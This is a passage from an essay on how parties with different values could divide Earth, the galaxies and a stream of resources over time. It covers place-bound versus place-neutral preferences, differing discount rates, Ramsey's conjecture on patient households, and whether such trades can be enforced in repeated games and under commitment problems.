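Nardo also considers the possibility that alien civilisations will limit humanity to between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the low end of that range would probably leave enough for mundane values, since a group that wanted only the Milky Way would be asking for one galaxy in 100,000.

### Three different attitudes to Earth

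The arrangements that Nardo and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe could involve three quite different kinds of agent.

A place-bound agent values a particular place for its own sake. Nardo's examples are religious commitments to Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges, which no copy elsewhere could satisfy. An easily satisfied agent wants good lives for a limited number of people and has little use for further resources. It would be equally happy with Earth or a similar planet in another galaxy. A place-neutral agent, such as a total utilitarian, cares only about how much it can produce with a resource. It wants both Earth and distant galaxies and prefers neither for its location, but Earth makes up only a minute fraction of what it wants.

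We could tell these agents apart with two offers. If we offered to swap Earth for an identical planet a billion light years away, the place-bound agent would refuse and the others would be indifferent. If we offered a thousand such planets for Earth, the place-bound agent would still refuse, the easily satisfied agent would see little benefit, and the place-neutral agent would accept.

Many of the arguments for a division by distance concern agents that are easily satisfied, not agents that care about a particular place. Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than we thought, and says the part of a person that enjoys weekend parties would be no happier. This is evidence of diminishing returns, but not that the parties have to be on Earth. Nardo also suggests that, for mundane values, 1% of the cosmos would be 99% as good as all of it, which again means that returns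 diminish very quickly. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse's example works if a common-sense utopia in one galaxy achieves most of the value that the majority could ever get, and any large galaxy might be enough.

Wanting an ordinary human life is also different from wanting to live on Earth. A reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave Earth. Nardo replied that they might have to, but not if their more traditional neighbours didn't mind. Someone could want a mechanical body and a home near the Parthenon, and someone else could want a traditional family life and not care which galaxy it was in. Shells around Earth suit the first person badly, and the second has no particular reason to stay near the centre.

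The source of the gain depends on whether a party is easily satisfied or place-bound. An easily satisfied party and a place-neutral one can both do well even if Earth no longer exists and the resources are identical galaxies, because the first can take one galaxy and leave the rest to the second. That gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. When a place-bound party bargains with a place-neutral one, the gain comes from the fact that they value the same places differently, and it remains even if both have strictly linear values.

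### What remains when only place matters?

Suppose a place-bound party values every hectare of Earth equally, however many it already has. It places a fraction *w* of total value on Earth and spreads the rest over all other resources in proportion to their quantity. The other party is place-neutral and equally strong. Since Earth is a negligible fraction of all resources by quantity, the value difference *d* is almost exactly *w*.

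The place-bound party should take Earth first, and then enough of the other resources to make the two scores equal. Each side then scores 1/(2 − *w*), the lower of the two limits that Elton and his colleagues proved, because only the place-neutral party can give something up and lose almost nothing. Each side scores 0.91 if *w* is 0.9, 0.67 if *w* is 0.5, and 0.53 if *w* is 0.1.

An agent can strongly prefer each unit of near resources and still have a small *w*. The Milky Way has only a billionth of the reachable starlight, so an agent with linear values would have to value a unit of energy there a billion times as much as a unit elsewhere to place half of the total value on the galaxy. If it valued that unit only a million times as much, it would place about 0.001 of the total value on the Milky Way, and a bargain with an equally strong place-neutral party would raise each side's score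 by about 0.05%. To place half of the total value on Earth, the agent would have to value a kilogram of Earth about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as much as a kilogram of an average star.

A much weaker preference can produce a larger gain if it extends across the whole reachable universe. For example, an agent might value galaxies less the farther they are from Earth, with their value falling steadily from full next to Earth to zero at the edge of the affectable universe. Its *d* relative to a place-neutral agent is about 0.32. If it takes every galaxy within 11.6 billion light years, it gets 35% of the galaxies, which are worth 65% of the total value to it. The place-neutral agent gets the other 65% of the galaxies. Each does almost a third better than it would with an even chance of getting everything, though neither cares about Earth in particular.

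An attachment to Earth leads to a large gain only if the agent cares little about the total of everything else. Caring little about each distant star is not enough, because there are so many stars. A person who wants to protect Earth and has no wishes for other galaxies meets this condition, but a person who wants to protect Earth and also wants as many happy lives as possible may not, even if they value Earth much more than any other planet.

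Dividing resources by distance also does not settle how to share the distant galaxies among parties who all want them. Suppose one party wants only Earth, while two others do not care about location and want to fill the universe with bliss and with wisdom respectively. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning everything. If the first party takes Earth and the other two each take half of the rest, their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, instead of 0.33 each. Everyone gains because the first party no longer competes for the galaxies. But the other two agree on how much each region is worth, so no further exchange of regions can help them both.

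A weakness of Nardo's outer shells is that simulated worlds and vast numbers of blissful minds would compete for much the same galaxies, and neither needs to be nearer to Earth than the other. One reader guessed that the arrangement would waste more than 90% of the possible value, and expected human moral views to diverge much further once people had enormous power.

### Near resources as a way to reach distant ones

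There is a more serious objection to treating nearby resources as a negligible part of what a place-neutral party wants. Human civilisation is near Earth, so anyone who wants distant galaxies has to start from here. Such a party might therefore want to control the solar system before anything else, even while placing almost no final value on it.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how such a start might work, using technology that does not yet exist but seems compatible with known physics. Machines on Mercury would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels. They would mine the planet, turn about half of its material into solar collectors and put these into orbit around the Sun. The collectors would send power back to Mercury, so the machines could mine faster and build more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take 31 years to dismantle Mercury and would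 remove most of its mass in the last four.

The collectors would then power launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a device, weighing perhaps 30 grams, that could copy itself from local materials when it arrived. In the most demanding case, the probes would use nuclear fusion to slow down. About 1.5 billion probes, two for each reachable galaxy, would leave at 80% of the speed of light, each weighing 15 tonnes. Launching them all would use as much energy as the Sun puts out in six hours. On arrival, the devices would build new collectors and launch probes at the surrounding stars, so two or three stages would be enough to reach every star.

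If this is roughly right, whoever controls the solar system could claim the reachable universe within decades. To add this to the Milky Way example, suppose the common-sense majority and the utilitarians are now equally strong, and the majority wants only the Milky Way. For the utilitarians, the Milky Way holds a billionth of the final value, so at first *d* is almost 1 and both sides can get almost everything they want.

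Now suppose that whoever holds the Milky Way can launch the first probes, and so is certain to get a fraction *s* of the other galaxies, whatever the two sides have agreed. The utilitarians then count the value of those galaxies as part of the Milky Way's, so the weight they give it rises from a billionth to about *s*, and the weight they give the remaining galaxies falls to 1 − *s*. The majority still puts all its weight on the Milky Way, so *d* falls to 1 − *s* and the best guaranteed share is 1/(1 + *s*).

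| Fraction of other galaxies that come with the Milky Way (*s*) | Value difference *d* | Score for each side | Gain over an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.5% |

If *s* is 0.5, for example, the utilitarians value the Milky Way 500 million times as much as they would for its own resources. They would insist on a third of it, leaving the majority only two thirds. If *s* is close to 1, the two sides want the same region almost equally, for completely different reasons, and a division gives them hardly more than a fight would. An estimate based only on final values can therefore greatly overstate the gains from a division.

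### When is brief or shared use enough?

The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the launch would need only one of them and less than 0.1% of the mass of that star's planets. On those figures, the table's assumption that a third of the Milky Way provides a third of the head start is far from true.

We can therefore divide the Milky Way into two parts, the launch site and everything else. If *s* is 0.9, the utilitarians place 0.9 of the value on the launch site, 0.1 on the galaxies that don't come with it and almost none on the rest of the Milky Way. The majority places nearly all the value on the rest of the Milky Way and, if it values all stars alike, only one part in 250 billion on the launch site. This brings the value difference *d* back up to almost 1. The utilitarians take one star and the other galaxies, the majority takes the rest of the Milky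 Way, and each gets nearly all it wants. Splitting a part into smaller ones can raise *d* but never lower it, because differences that cancelled out inside the larger part now count separately.

This reply is weaker if the majority cares about the star that the utilitarians need. Someone devoted to Earth would not want to give up the Sun. But the utilitarians might need its full output for only six hours, a negligible part of the roughly 5 billion years it will keep shining. They could also use less power for longer. With a thousandth of the Sun's output, the launch would take about eight months, and at the current rate, less than one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies would become unreachable during that delay. Only one two-billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so the collectors could leave that light alone.

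The utilitarians could even send out a single small expedition and otherwise leave the solar system untouched. Armstrong and Sandberg note that the same method should work at dimmer stars. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a craft travelling at 1% of the speed of light would arrive in about 420 years. On Ord's figures, the utilitarians would lose less than one part in 10 million of the galaxies through the delay. A place-bound party could then keep every planet, including Mercury. The problem hardly arises with an easily satisfied party, since it could move to another star if someone needed the Sun.

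These replies depend on the launch using few resources, and Armstrong and Sandberg say their most vulnerable assumptions are about the density of intergalactic dust and the efficiency of the rockets. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, getting beyond the Local Group might be very difficult. The Milky Way would then be one of the two largest galaxies within reach, rather than a billionth of the stock. If it held 40% of the stars in the group, *d* would fall to 0.6 even if the Milky Way had no value as a launch site.

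Shared use may also fail because each side fears what the other will launch. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation might send probes everywhere to stop rivals from getting there first, because doing so would take so few resources. A party with this motive wants to keep others away from the launch site, so a few hours of access will not satisfy it. The danger is greatest before the first launch. Probes that leave early at close to the speed of light may be impossible to catch, so control of the solar system matters much less to the party that sent them after they have left. Control may still matter if late arrivals could conquer a galaxy that someone else had already settled.

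Whether the use is brief depends on how patient the near party is. The six-hour figure assumes 30-gram devices. With 500-tonne devices, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a reasonable upper limit, the launch would use the Sun's entire output for between 938 and 11,400 years, depending on the type of rocket. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would not consider that brief. The utilitarians could offer to use only a hundredth of the sunlight for up to 1.1 million years, and would still lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies.

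## What if one party discounts the future more than the other?

Two parties who are indifferent to location can still gain from a division if one is less patient than the other. The impatient party can use the resources first, and the patient party can have them afterwards. How much they gain depends on whether resources left unused today are lost or can grow.

### When should the impatient party hand over?

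Suppose Mara and Jonas inherit a hot spring that gives the same amount of heat every day for ever. They can't store the heat, and using it today doesn't affect tomorrow's supply. Both value each day's heat linearly and care about the spring's whole future, but Jonas discounts the future at 2% a year and Mara at 1%. As before, each has an even chance of winning everything in court.

At a constant discount rate *ρ*, a benefit *t* years away is worth *e*<sup>−*ρt*</sup> times as much as the same benefit today. A unit of heat 70 years from now is worth about half a present unit to Mara and a quarter of one to Jonas. If Mara gives Jonas one unit today for three units in 70 years, he gets 1 unit for heat he values at 0.74 present units, and she gives up 1 unit for heat she values at 1.49.

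We can turn discount weights into a value measure by scaling them to add up to 1 over the whole future. The weight on the first *T* years is then 1 − *e*<sup>−*ρT*</sup>, and the weight on everything after that is *e*<sup>−*ρT*</sup>. Jonas puts 0.33 of the total value on the first 20 years, while Mara puts 0.18 on them. The formulas for dividing a forest and a lake also apply to dividing periods of time.

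At the start, Jonas puts twice as much weight on each day as Mara does. The ratio of his weight to hers falls steadily, to 1 after 69 years and to one half after 139. Ranking the days by this ratio puts them in date order, so every efficient division gives Jonas all the heat until some time *T* and Mara all of it afterwards.

Their scores are equal when 1 − *e*<sup>−0.02*T*</sup> = *e*<sup>−0.01*T*</sup>, which gives a handover after 48 years and a score of 0.618 each. Jonas puts more weight on each day than Mara does for the first 69 years. Those years are worth 0.75 to him and 0.5 to her, so *d* is 0.25. The Nash solution is almost the same, with a handover after 50 years and scores of 0.63 for Jonas and 0.61 for Mara.

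The numbers match those for the one-kilometre strip of land because the two problems are mathematically identical. We can label each moment with the fraction of Mara's value that is still to come. Her value is then spread evenly over the labels from 1 down to 0, and Jonas's value at each label is proportional to the label.

Only the ratio of the two discount rates matters, not the rates themselves. If both rates were ten times lower, the handover would come after 481 years instead of 48, but *d* and the scores would be the same. Let *k* be the impatient party's rate divided by the patient party's. If Mara's score is *x*, a fraction *x* of her value lies after the handover. The fraction of Jonas's value that lies after it is *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, because he discounts *k* times as fast. His score is therefore 1 − *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the two scores are equal when *x* + *x*<sup>*k*</sup> = 1.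 The value difference is

*d* = (1 − 1/*k*) × *k*<sup>−1/(*k* − 1)</sup>

The second factor is the fraction of Mara's value that still lies ahead on the day that she and Jonas weight equally. Jonas's fraction is 1/*k* as large, and *d* is Mara's fraction minus his.

| Ratio of discount rates (*k*) | Value difference *d* | Score for each side | Gain over an even chance of everything | Handover if the impatient party discounts at 2% a year |
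|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 3% | 36 years |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 24% | 48 years |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 67% | 90 years |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 93% | 170 years |

The gains are somewhat smaller than for two parties with opposite preferences. When each side valued its favourite part ten times as much as the other, both scored 0.91, but with a tenfold difference in discount rates they score only 0.84. Mara minds waiting less than Jonas does, but she doesn't prefer late heat to early heat.

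A large difference in patience can let a weak party gain a lot from a deal. Suppose *k* is 100 and Mara has only a 1% chance of winning in court. If Jonas agrees to hand over the spring after 300 years, his score rises from 0.99 to 0.998 and hers from 0.01 to 0.94. If Jonas instead has the 1% chance, 40 years at the spring would raise his score from 0.01 to 0.55 and Mara's from 0.99 to 0.992.

The formula breaks down for a party that doesn't discount at all, because a constant flow that lasts forever would be infinitely valuable to that party. But real flows end, and if the spring runs dry after a billion years and Mara values every year equally, Jonas could take roughly the first 700 years and Mara the rest. Each would lose less than a millionth of the value they would get from having the whole flow.

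Things become more complicated when the parties have to divide indivisible prizes instead of a smooth flow. Salonen and Vartiainen (2007), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, study an endless series of equal prizes, each of which goes to either a patient or an impatient player. They prove that in any efficient allocation the patient player goes on receiving prizes for ever, unless the impatient player gets every prize. (This assumes that the patient player doesn't value the first prize more than all the later ones together. If both players do, every allocation is efficient and they have nothing to trade.)

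They also find that the curve of efficient outcomes has jumps everywhere. If the patient player insists on slightly more, the most the impatient player can get may drop suddenly, which makes that maximum very hard to calculate. Linear parties can avoid the problem by using lotteries. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, allow lotteries and confirm that players can gain by trading payoffs across time, but add that the players could not sustain many of these trades.

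### What changes when near resources can grow?

Heat from the spring is lost if nobody uses it, but many other resources can be saved or invested. Jonas could burn a tonne of timber this winter, or Mara could use it to build a sawmill. If resources can grow, the patient party also wants them early, because it can invest them and have more to spend later. The launch site in the solar system posed the same difficulty.

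Suppose that anyone can invest at a constant return of 1% a year and that Mara discounts the future at only 0.02% a year. Because the return exceeds her discount rate and her values are linear, she will reinvest everything until some distant date and only then spend it. By that date, a unit that arrived today will have grown to twice the size of one that arrives 69 years from now, so it is worth twice as much to her. The weight she puts on each arrival date therefore falls by 1% a year, which is set by the rate of return and not by her own discount rate.

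Jonas, who discounts at 2%, would still rather consume everything as soon as he gets it. The gains now depend on the ratio of his discount rate to the rate of return, instead of to Mara's discount rate. Without investment, the ratio is 100 and each scores 0.97. A return of 0.2% lowers the ratio to 10 and each score to 0.84, and a return of 1% lowers them to 2 and 0.62. At 2% or more, Jonas, like Mara, has no reason to consume early. Both then weigh early and late arrivals in the same way, so *d* is zero and no division is better for both than an even chance of everything.

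Investment adds to the stock the two sides are dividing, which the scores don't measure. A very productive investment can therefore make both sides richer while removing their reason to divide resources by date.

Returns cannot stay constant forever, because the best opportunities eventually run out. If machines could dismantle Mercury as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, returns in space might be enormous for a few decades and then fall sharply. During the boom, patient and impatient parties would compete for the same early resources. Afterwards, the situation might be more like the hot spring, because starlight is lost unless someone collects it.

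### Why might the most patient household end up owning everything?

Economists have long studied what happens when households with different discount rates save, spend and trade in the same economy. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey imagined families that live for ever and discount the future at constant but different rates. In his model, the amount of labour is fixed, and the interest rate is the amount one more unit of capital adds to the country's income.

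In this model, each family compares the interest rate with its own discount rate. If the interest rate is higher, the family saves, and its spending rises over time. If the interest rate is lower, the family spends its capital and then borrows as much as it can. The economy can't reach equilibrium until every family has reached a limit. Ramsey assumed an upper limit he called bliss, where more income no longer makes a family better off, and a lower limit, where a family can barely stay alive. He concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

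Later economists dropped the upper limit and concluded that patient families would keep accumulating capital, lowering the interest rate until it equals the discount rate of the most patient family. If three families have discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the interest rate settles at 1%. At that rate, the second and third families prefer to spend now, so they run down their savings.

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed the conjecture for an economy in a steady state where nobody can borrow. Such an economy has exactly one steady state, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and every other household consumes its wages. The borrowing ban protects the impatient households' later consumption, since they can't pledge future wages to pay for consumption today. Bewley (1982) removed the ban and found that after some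 finite time, everyone except the most patient consumes nothing.

Becker's result left open whether an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved that it would in a model where time is continuous and households can't borrow. From any starting point, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, even if it began with nothing but its wages. The other households' capital runs out completely instead of only shrinking towards zero. An impatient household with capital left can spend more than it earns, but its spending keeps falling, and by the time its spending has fallen to its wage, the capital is gone.

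The result depends on whether the model treats time as continuous or as a series of separate steps, such as years. With separate steps, the less patient households still repeatedly run out of capital, but they may recover it in between. *On Ramsey equilibrium*, by Becker, Dubey and Mitra, even gives an example in which the most patient household repeatedly has no capital. Mitra and Sorger warn against intuitive explanations that ignore the difference between the two treatments of time, though they don't claim that continuous time is more realistic.

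Unlike the hot spring example, all these models assume that consumption has diminishing returns, which makes the handover gradual rather than sudden. If the value of heat to Mara and Jonas grew with the logarithm of the amount, an efficient division would give both of them some heat every day, but the ratio of Jonas's share to Mara's would halve every 69 years. After 700 years, it would be about a thousandth of its starting value.

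How much the impatient households end up consuming depends largely on their wages. Suppose Mara and Jonas earn the same wage, borrowing is impossible, and wages make up two thirds of the economy's income after depreciation. Once Mara owns all the capital, Jonas consumes a third of the total and she consumes the rest. If wages were only a tenth of income, he would consume 5%. If the parties were dividing natural resources and had no labour to sell, he would get nothing.

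Easier credit makes the impatient poorer in the long run. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let households borrow against a fixed number of years of future wages. In the steady state, every household except the most patient one has borrowed as much as the rules permit, and the most patient household owns all the capital and the debts. According to their equations, an impatient household that can borrow against the next 70 years of wages at 1% interest ends up paying half its wage in interest forever. As the limit lengthens further, its consumption approaches zero, the level Bewley found. In return, the impatient households consume more in the early years.

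A small patient party may therefore gain a great deal by saving. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) finds that a philanthropist who is more patient than a cause's other funders often does best to invest and spend nothing until he is rich enough to steer the timing of everyone's funding through subsidies. The relative gain from this strategy grows without limit as his initial share of the wealth shrinks towards zero. A patient party with little power may thus prefer a long peace to a fight, even without a special bargain, if it can trust others to respect its property for generations.

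Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. Kreiner, Lassen and colleagues (2019) measured the patience of a large sample of middle-aged Danes in experiments with real money and compared the results with official records of their wealth. More patient people ranked higher in the wealth distribution, even after the researchers controlled for education, income, parental wealth and attitudes to risk. The results suggest that saving behaviour explains part of the association, but they do not show that one household will eventually own everything.

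### When do less patient households keep some capital?

Population growth can be enough to prevent the most patient households from owning all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, add a stream of new households that live for ever but arrive with no capital, and that existing households ignore in their plans. When capital and labour can substitute for each other in production, the economy has a single steady state per head, in which either the most patient households own all the capital, as in Ramsey's conjecture, or less patient households own some too.

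A likely reason is that newcomers without savings keep capital scarce. The interest rate then stays above the discount rate of the most patient households. If it also exceeds the discount rate of the next most patient households, they have a reason to save too. Bouché and Pakhnin show that a government can move the economy from the first form to the second by introducing public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy for capital.

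The models also assume that patience never changes within a family. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) instead describes an economy in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. A patient parent's fortune may then go to a child who spends it. More patient people are still richer on average, but they never own everything.

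If patience depends on a household's circumstances, ownership may or may not become concentrated. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016), discount rates vary and households act strategically instead of taking prices as given, and ownership does not become concentrated in one household. Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, treats patience as something that households can build by investing in it, for example through education, and that decays if they neglect it. In his model, households that start with enough wealth and patience invest in both and grow richer, while those below a threshold let their patience decay and end up with nothing. Two classes appear again, but a household's starting position now helps determine which one it joins.

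Productivity matters as well. In the growth model of *Time preference and productivity* (2026), borrowers must offer collateral, and a single agent eventually does all the producing. If the collateral requirement is weak enough, this is the most productive agent. If the requirement is stricter, it may be someone else, and patience helps determine who. An impatient party that was unusually good at using resources might therefore still run the economy, though it would not necessarily own it.

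These exceptions weaken the prediction for ordinary societies, where people die, have children and pay taxes. They may matter less for a few parties with fixed goals and no natural lifespan, who are closer to the immortal families Ramsey assumed.

### Can the impatient party complain about a bargain it agreed to?

Jonas accepted every exchange and still ends up with no heat. Hayashi explains why this outcome is acceptable by economists' usual standards. In a market without borrowing limits, the outcome is efficient when judged by households' initial preferences. If households begin with equal capital and earnings, nobody would want to swap their whole lifetime plan for anyone else's. The same is true of the hot spring. Jonas values his 48 years at 0.618 and Mara's share at 0.382, while Mara values her share at 0.618 and his at 0.382.

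A ban on borrowing lets impatient people keep their wages, but it also blocks trades that both sides want. Mitra and Sorger prove that the outcome in their model is efficient only in the sense that no other pattern of investment could raise total consumption at some times without lowering it at others. Jonas might still want to sell a future year's wages for some of Mara's present consumption, and she might be glad to buy them, but the ban that protects him in the long run also prevents this trade.

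Hayashi has two objections to the usual verdict. The first is that consumption happens over time, so it may not be enough to judge a plan only from its starting date. Even if Jonas planned his own poverty, we can still ask whether it is acceptable when it comes. The second is that a "household" that lives forever is really a family, and nobody chooses which family or generation to be born into, or how patient their ancestors were.

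The second objection seems much stronger to me than the first when the impatient party is a group of people.

Jonas gives heat in year 100 only 0.135 times the weight he gives heat today, but his descendants in year 100 will not value their own comfort any less because they were born later. When he trades away their heat, he benefits and they have less of it. If the impatient party is a single long-lived agent, it suffers the later loss itself, but it will have an obvious motive to break the agreement when the handover comes.

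One remedy is to keep the resource in public ownership. In *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, Borissov and Pakhnin (2016) find that when people differ in patience, private ownership of an exhaustible resource leads to more inequality than public ownership in which people vote on how fast to use it. Private ownership lets impatient people sell their shares of the resource, which public ownership prevents.

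Another remedy is to guarantee the impatient party a minimum that it can't trade away. Suppose Jonas's family permanently keeps a tenth of the heat after the handover. When the ratio of discount rates is 2, the handover that makes their scores equal comes after about 41 years instead of 48, and each scores 0.60 instead of 0.62. The guarantee lowers the scores more when Mara is much more patient. At a ratio of 100, both scores fall from 0.97 to 0.88, because she gives up a tenth of the later heat, which she values highly and Jonas hardly values at all.

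Even then, a smaller guarantee that let Jonas's family keep a thousandth of the heat would lower each score by less than 0.001. A thousandth of a stock as large as the Milky Way would still be about 250 million stars, far more than an impatient party's descendants would need to live well.

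## Can a trade across time be kept once the impatient party has been paid?

When Jonas agrees to hand over the hot spring after 48 years, the deal is worth 0.618 to him. By year 48 he has had everything Mara promised him, and keeping his word is worth nothing to him because he would get no more heat. He could instead go back to court, where he has an even chance of keeping the spring for ever. Because he discounts at a constant rate, owning the spring for ever is worth as much to him in year 48 as it was on the first day, so breaking the agreement is worth 0.5. Mara can foresee this, so she has no reason to give up the early years unless something will make him leave.

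The trade works like a loan, as Kochov and Song point out in *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting* (2020). The impatient party borrows from the patient one and repays later, and the lender needs a credible way to punish a borrower who doesn't repay.

### Why more patience doesn't solve the problem

Game theorists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice each round and can react to each other's earlier moves. An agreement is self-enforcing, or an equilibrium, if neither player can ever gain by departing from it alone. When players discount the future equally, their average payoffs are a mixture of single-round payoffs. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any such mixture that gives each of them more than they could secure without the other's cooperation.

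Lehrer and Pauzner proved that two players who discount at different rates can trade across time to reach payoffs that no mixture of single-round outcomes could give. They also showed that many of these trades are not equilibria, however patient both players are, even when each player's total payoff is higher than what they could secure alone.

An example in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* (Dasgupta and Ghosh 2019) shows why. In each round, Mara and Jonas choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives Jonas's payoff first and Mara's second.

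| | Mara cooperates | Mara defects |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Jonas defects | 9, 0 | 4, 2 |

Suppose Jonas values each round 0.99 times as much as the one before, and Mara 0.9999 times as much. They agree that he will defect and she will cooperate for 500 rounds, then swap roles forever. Jonas's payoff averages 8.94 and Mara's 6.66, with each round weighted by how much that player values it. If they couldn't trade across time and Jonas still averaged 8.94, Mara would average less than 0.1.

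In round 501, however, Jonas is supposed to start accepting 0 in every round. By defecting, he can get at least 4 in every round whatever Mara does, so she can't threaten him with anything worse than the agreement itself. Patience usually helps people cooperate because it gives more weight to future punishment. It doesn't help here because it also gives more weight to what Jonas would lose in future rounds by keeping his word.

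Part of the trade can survive if Jonas always has something left to lose. After round 500, Mara could cooperate in four rounds out of five and defect in the fifth, while Jonas cooperated throughout. He would then average 4 and she 5.4. With slightly better terms, he would have a reason to continue. Over the whole game, he would average almost 9 and Mara about 5.1, instead of 6.66. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that Mara cannot average more than 5.4 when she is the more patient player, and that no discount rates would allow an equilibrium with 8.9 for Jonas and 6.9 for her.

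They also show how to keep the players to their agreement during the opening rounds. If one player breaks it, the other punishes the breach for a while, and then both resume where they left off. Any reward for carrying out the punishment comes only after the opening rounds.

Kochov and Song trace the difficulty to what drives Ramsey's conjecture about patient families. Efficiency requires the patient player to eventually get as much as possible, which in this type of game leaves the impatient player with less than he could secure alone. They also study otherwise identical players whose patience depends on how well they are doing. If success makes players less patient, efficient plans settle into taking turns, and both players keep a reason to continue. If success makes players more patient, one player gets further and further ahead under most efficient plans, and the only efficient plan the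 players can sustain in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate in every round.

### An experiment in which people kept the agreement

People can find and keep trades across time when the game gives them no reason to cheat. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with 204 participants at Princeton. In each round, two players tried to coordinate on one of two outcomes, and both got nothing if they failed. One outcome gave the first player 6 points and the second 1, and the other did the reverse.

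The researchers created different discount rates by varying the chance that a player's points would continue to count after each round. A player whose points had a 30% chance of still counting in the next round should value that round 0.3 times as much as the current one. Each participant played ten repeated games of at least 12 rounds, each with a new, randomly chosen partner. Players learned only at the end of each block of 12 rounds whether their points had stopped counting. Before each game, the two players could discuss their plans in an online chat.

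The table shows what happened in the last five games. "Took turns" means the players alternated between the two outcomes. "Traded across time" means one player got the 6 points for the first few rounds and the other got them from then on.

| Chances of continuing | Participants | Took turns | Traded across time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 42 | 53% | 19% |
| 90% and 90% | 46 | 91% | 0% |
| 40% and 30% | 56 | 39% | 22% |
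| 90% and 30% | 60 | 1% | 93% |

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the impatient player got the high payoff for the first three rounds in 70% of the trades and for the first two in 29%. Weighting each round by its discount factor, the two-round arrangement gives the impatient player an average of 5.55 points and the patient player 5.05. The three-round arrangement gives them 5.87 and 4.65, a slightly lower total. Taking turns, with the impatient player going first, gives them 4.85 and 3.37.

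Even a small difference in patience helped players coordinate. When both had a 30% chance of continuing, each wanted the first high payoff, and 10% of the chats ended without agreement. When one player's chance was 40%, fewer than 1% did, and the less patient player usually went first.

Agranov and colleagues saw no player break an agreed trade in the games with factors of 0.9 and 0.3. This is good evidence that people can work out such trades and that patient players will make concessions first, but much weaker evidence that an impatient party would give up something valuable it could keep. Once the patient player started choosing its favourite outcome, the impatient player got 1 point by going along and nothing by resisting. Breaking the agreed pattern in any round would have lowered the breaker's payoff in that round. The agreement also still offered the impatient player more than the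 average of about 0.86 points a round that it could guarantee alone. By contrast, Jonas could secure 4 in the prisoner's dilemma above, and the agreement offered him 0.

The impatient players also had little at stake by the time they had to make concessions, because the chance that their fourth round would count was only 2.7%. Jonas, by contrast, cares as much about the years ahead when his turn ends as he did at the start.

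Some players did break agreements when the early rounds mattered to both. In 14 pairs from the two groups where both players were impatient, the players agreed to take turns and then one of them broke the agreement within the first two rounds. In 11 of these pairs, the other player responded in the next round by choosing the action that could earn them the high payoff. The chats probably made agreement easier, and the experiment doesn't show how often players would have found these trades without chatting.

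### When the first payment changes who would win

Jonas may become harder to remove while he holds the spring, for example by fortifying it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a peaceful bargain to a war, but at least one of them can't make a believable promise to keep it. Fearon showed that this can cause a war even when both sides agree about their chances of winning and understand each other's motives perfectly. The side that is losing strength attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later.

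*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the general mechanism. Two sides divide a flow of benefits, and neither can commit to how it will act in the future. Either can fight to secure a share of the whole flow, though fighting destroys part of it. If one side is about to become stronger, the most it can credibly offer is everything today plus whatever it won't be able to take by force later. If the other side could get more by fighting now, it fights.

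Suppose the spring produces one unit of heat a year and both heirs value each year 0.95 times as much as the one before, so that all the heat together is worth 20 units. Fighting would destroy a tenth of it. Mara has an even chance of winning today, so a fight is worth 9 units to her. If Jonas's chance will rise to 80% next year, a fight will then be worth 14.4 units to him. The most he can credibly offer her today is this year's heat plus 0.95 × (20 − 14.4), or about 6.3 units. She would rather fight, although a peaceful division could leave both better off.

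The speed of the change also matters. If Jonas's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year for six years, he could credibly offer Mara all the heat during those years and 28% of it afterwards. That would be worth 9.4 units to her, so she would have no reason to fight. Powell's model shows why the patient party should worry about what the other side can build with an early payment. But it gives both sides the same discount rate, so it doesn't describe the original trade between a patient and an impatient party.

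Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was that they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more. The result was a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

The same problem affects lotteries for indivisible prizes. Powell points out that the loser may refuse to accept the result, so a lottery works only if something makes the loser comply.

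### Paying in instalments

One remedy is never to finish paying the impatient party. Jonas could receive a permanent share of the heat after the handover, just large enough that he would prefer it to a fight. This would give him a reason to keep his word and would also protect his descendants. How much of the gain this saves depends on how damaging a fight would be.

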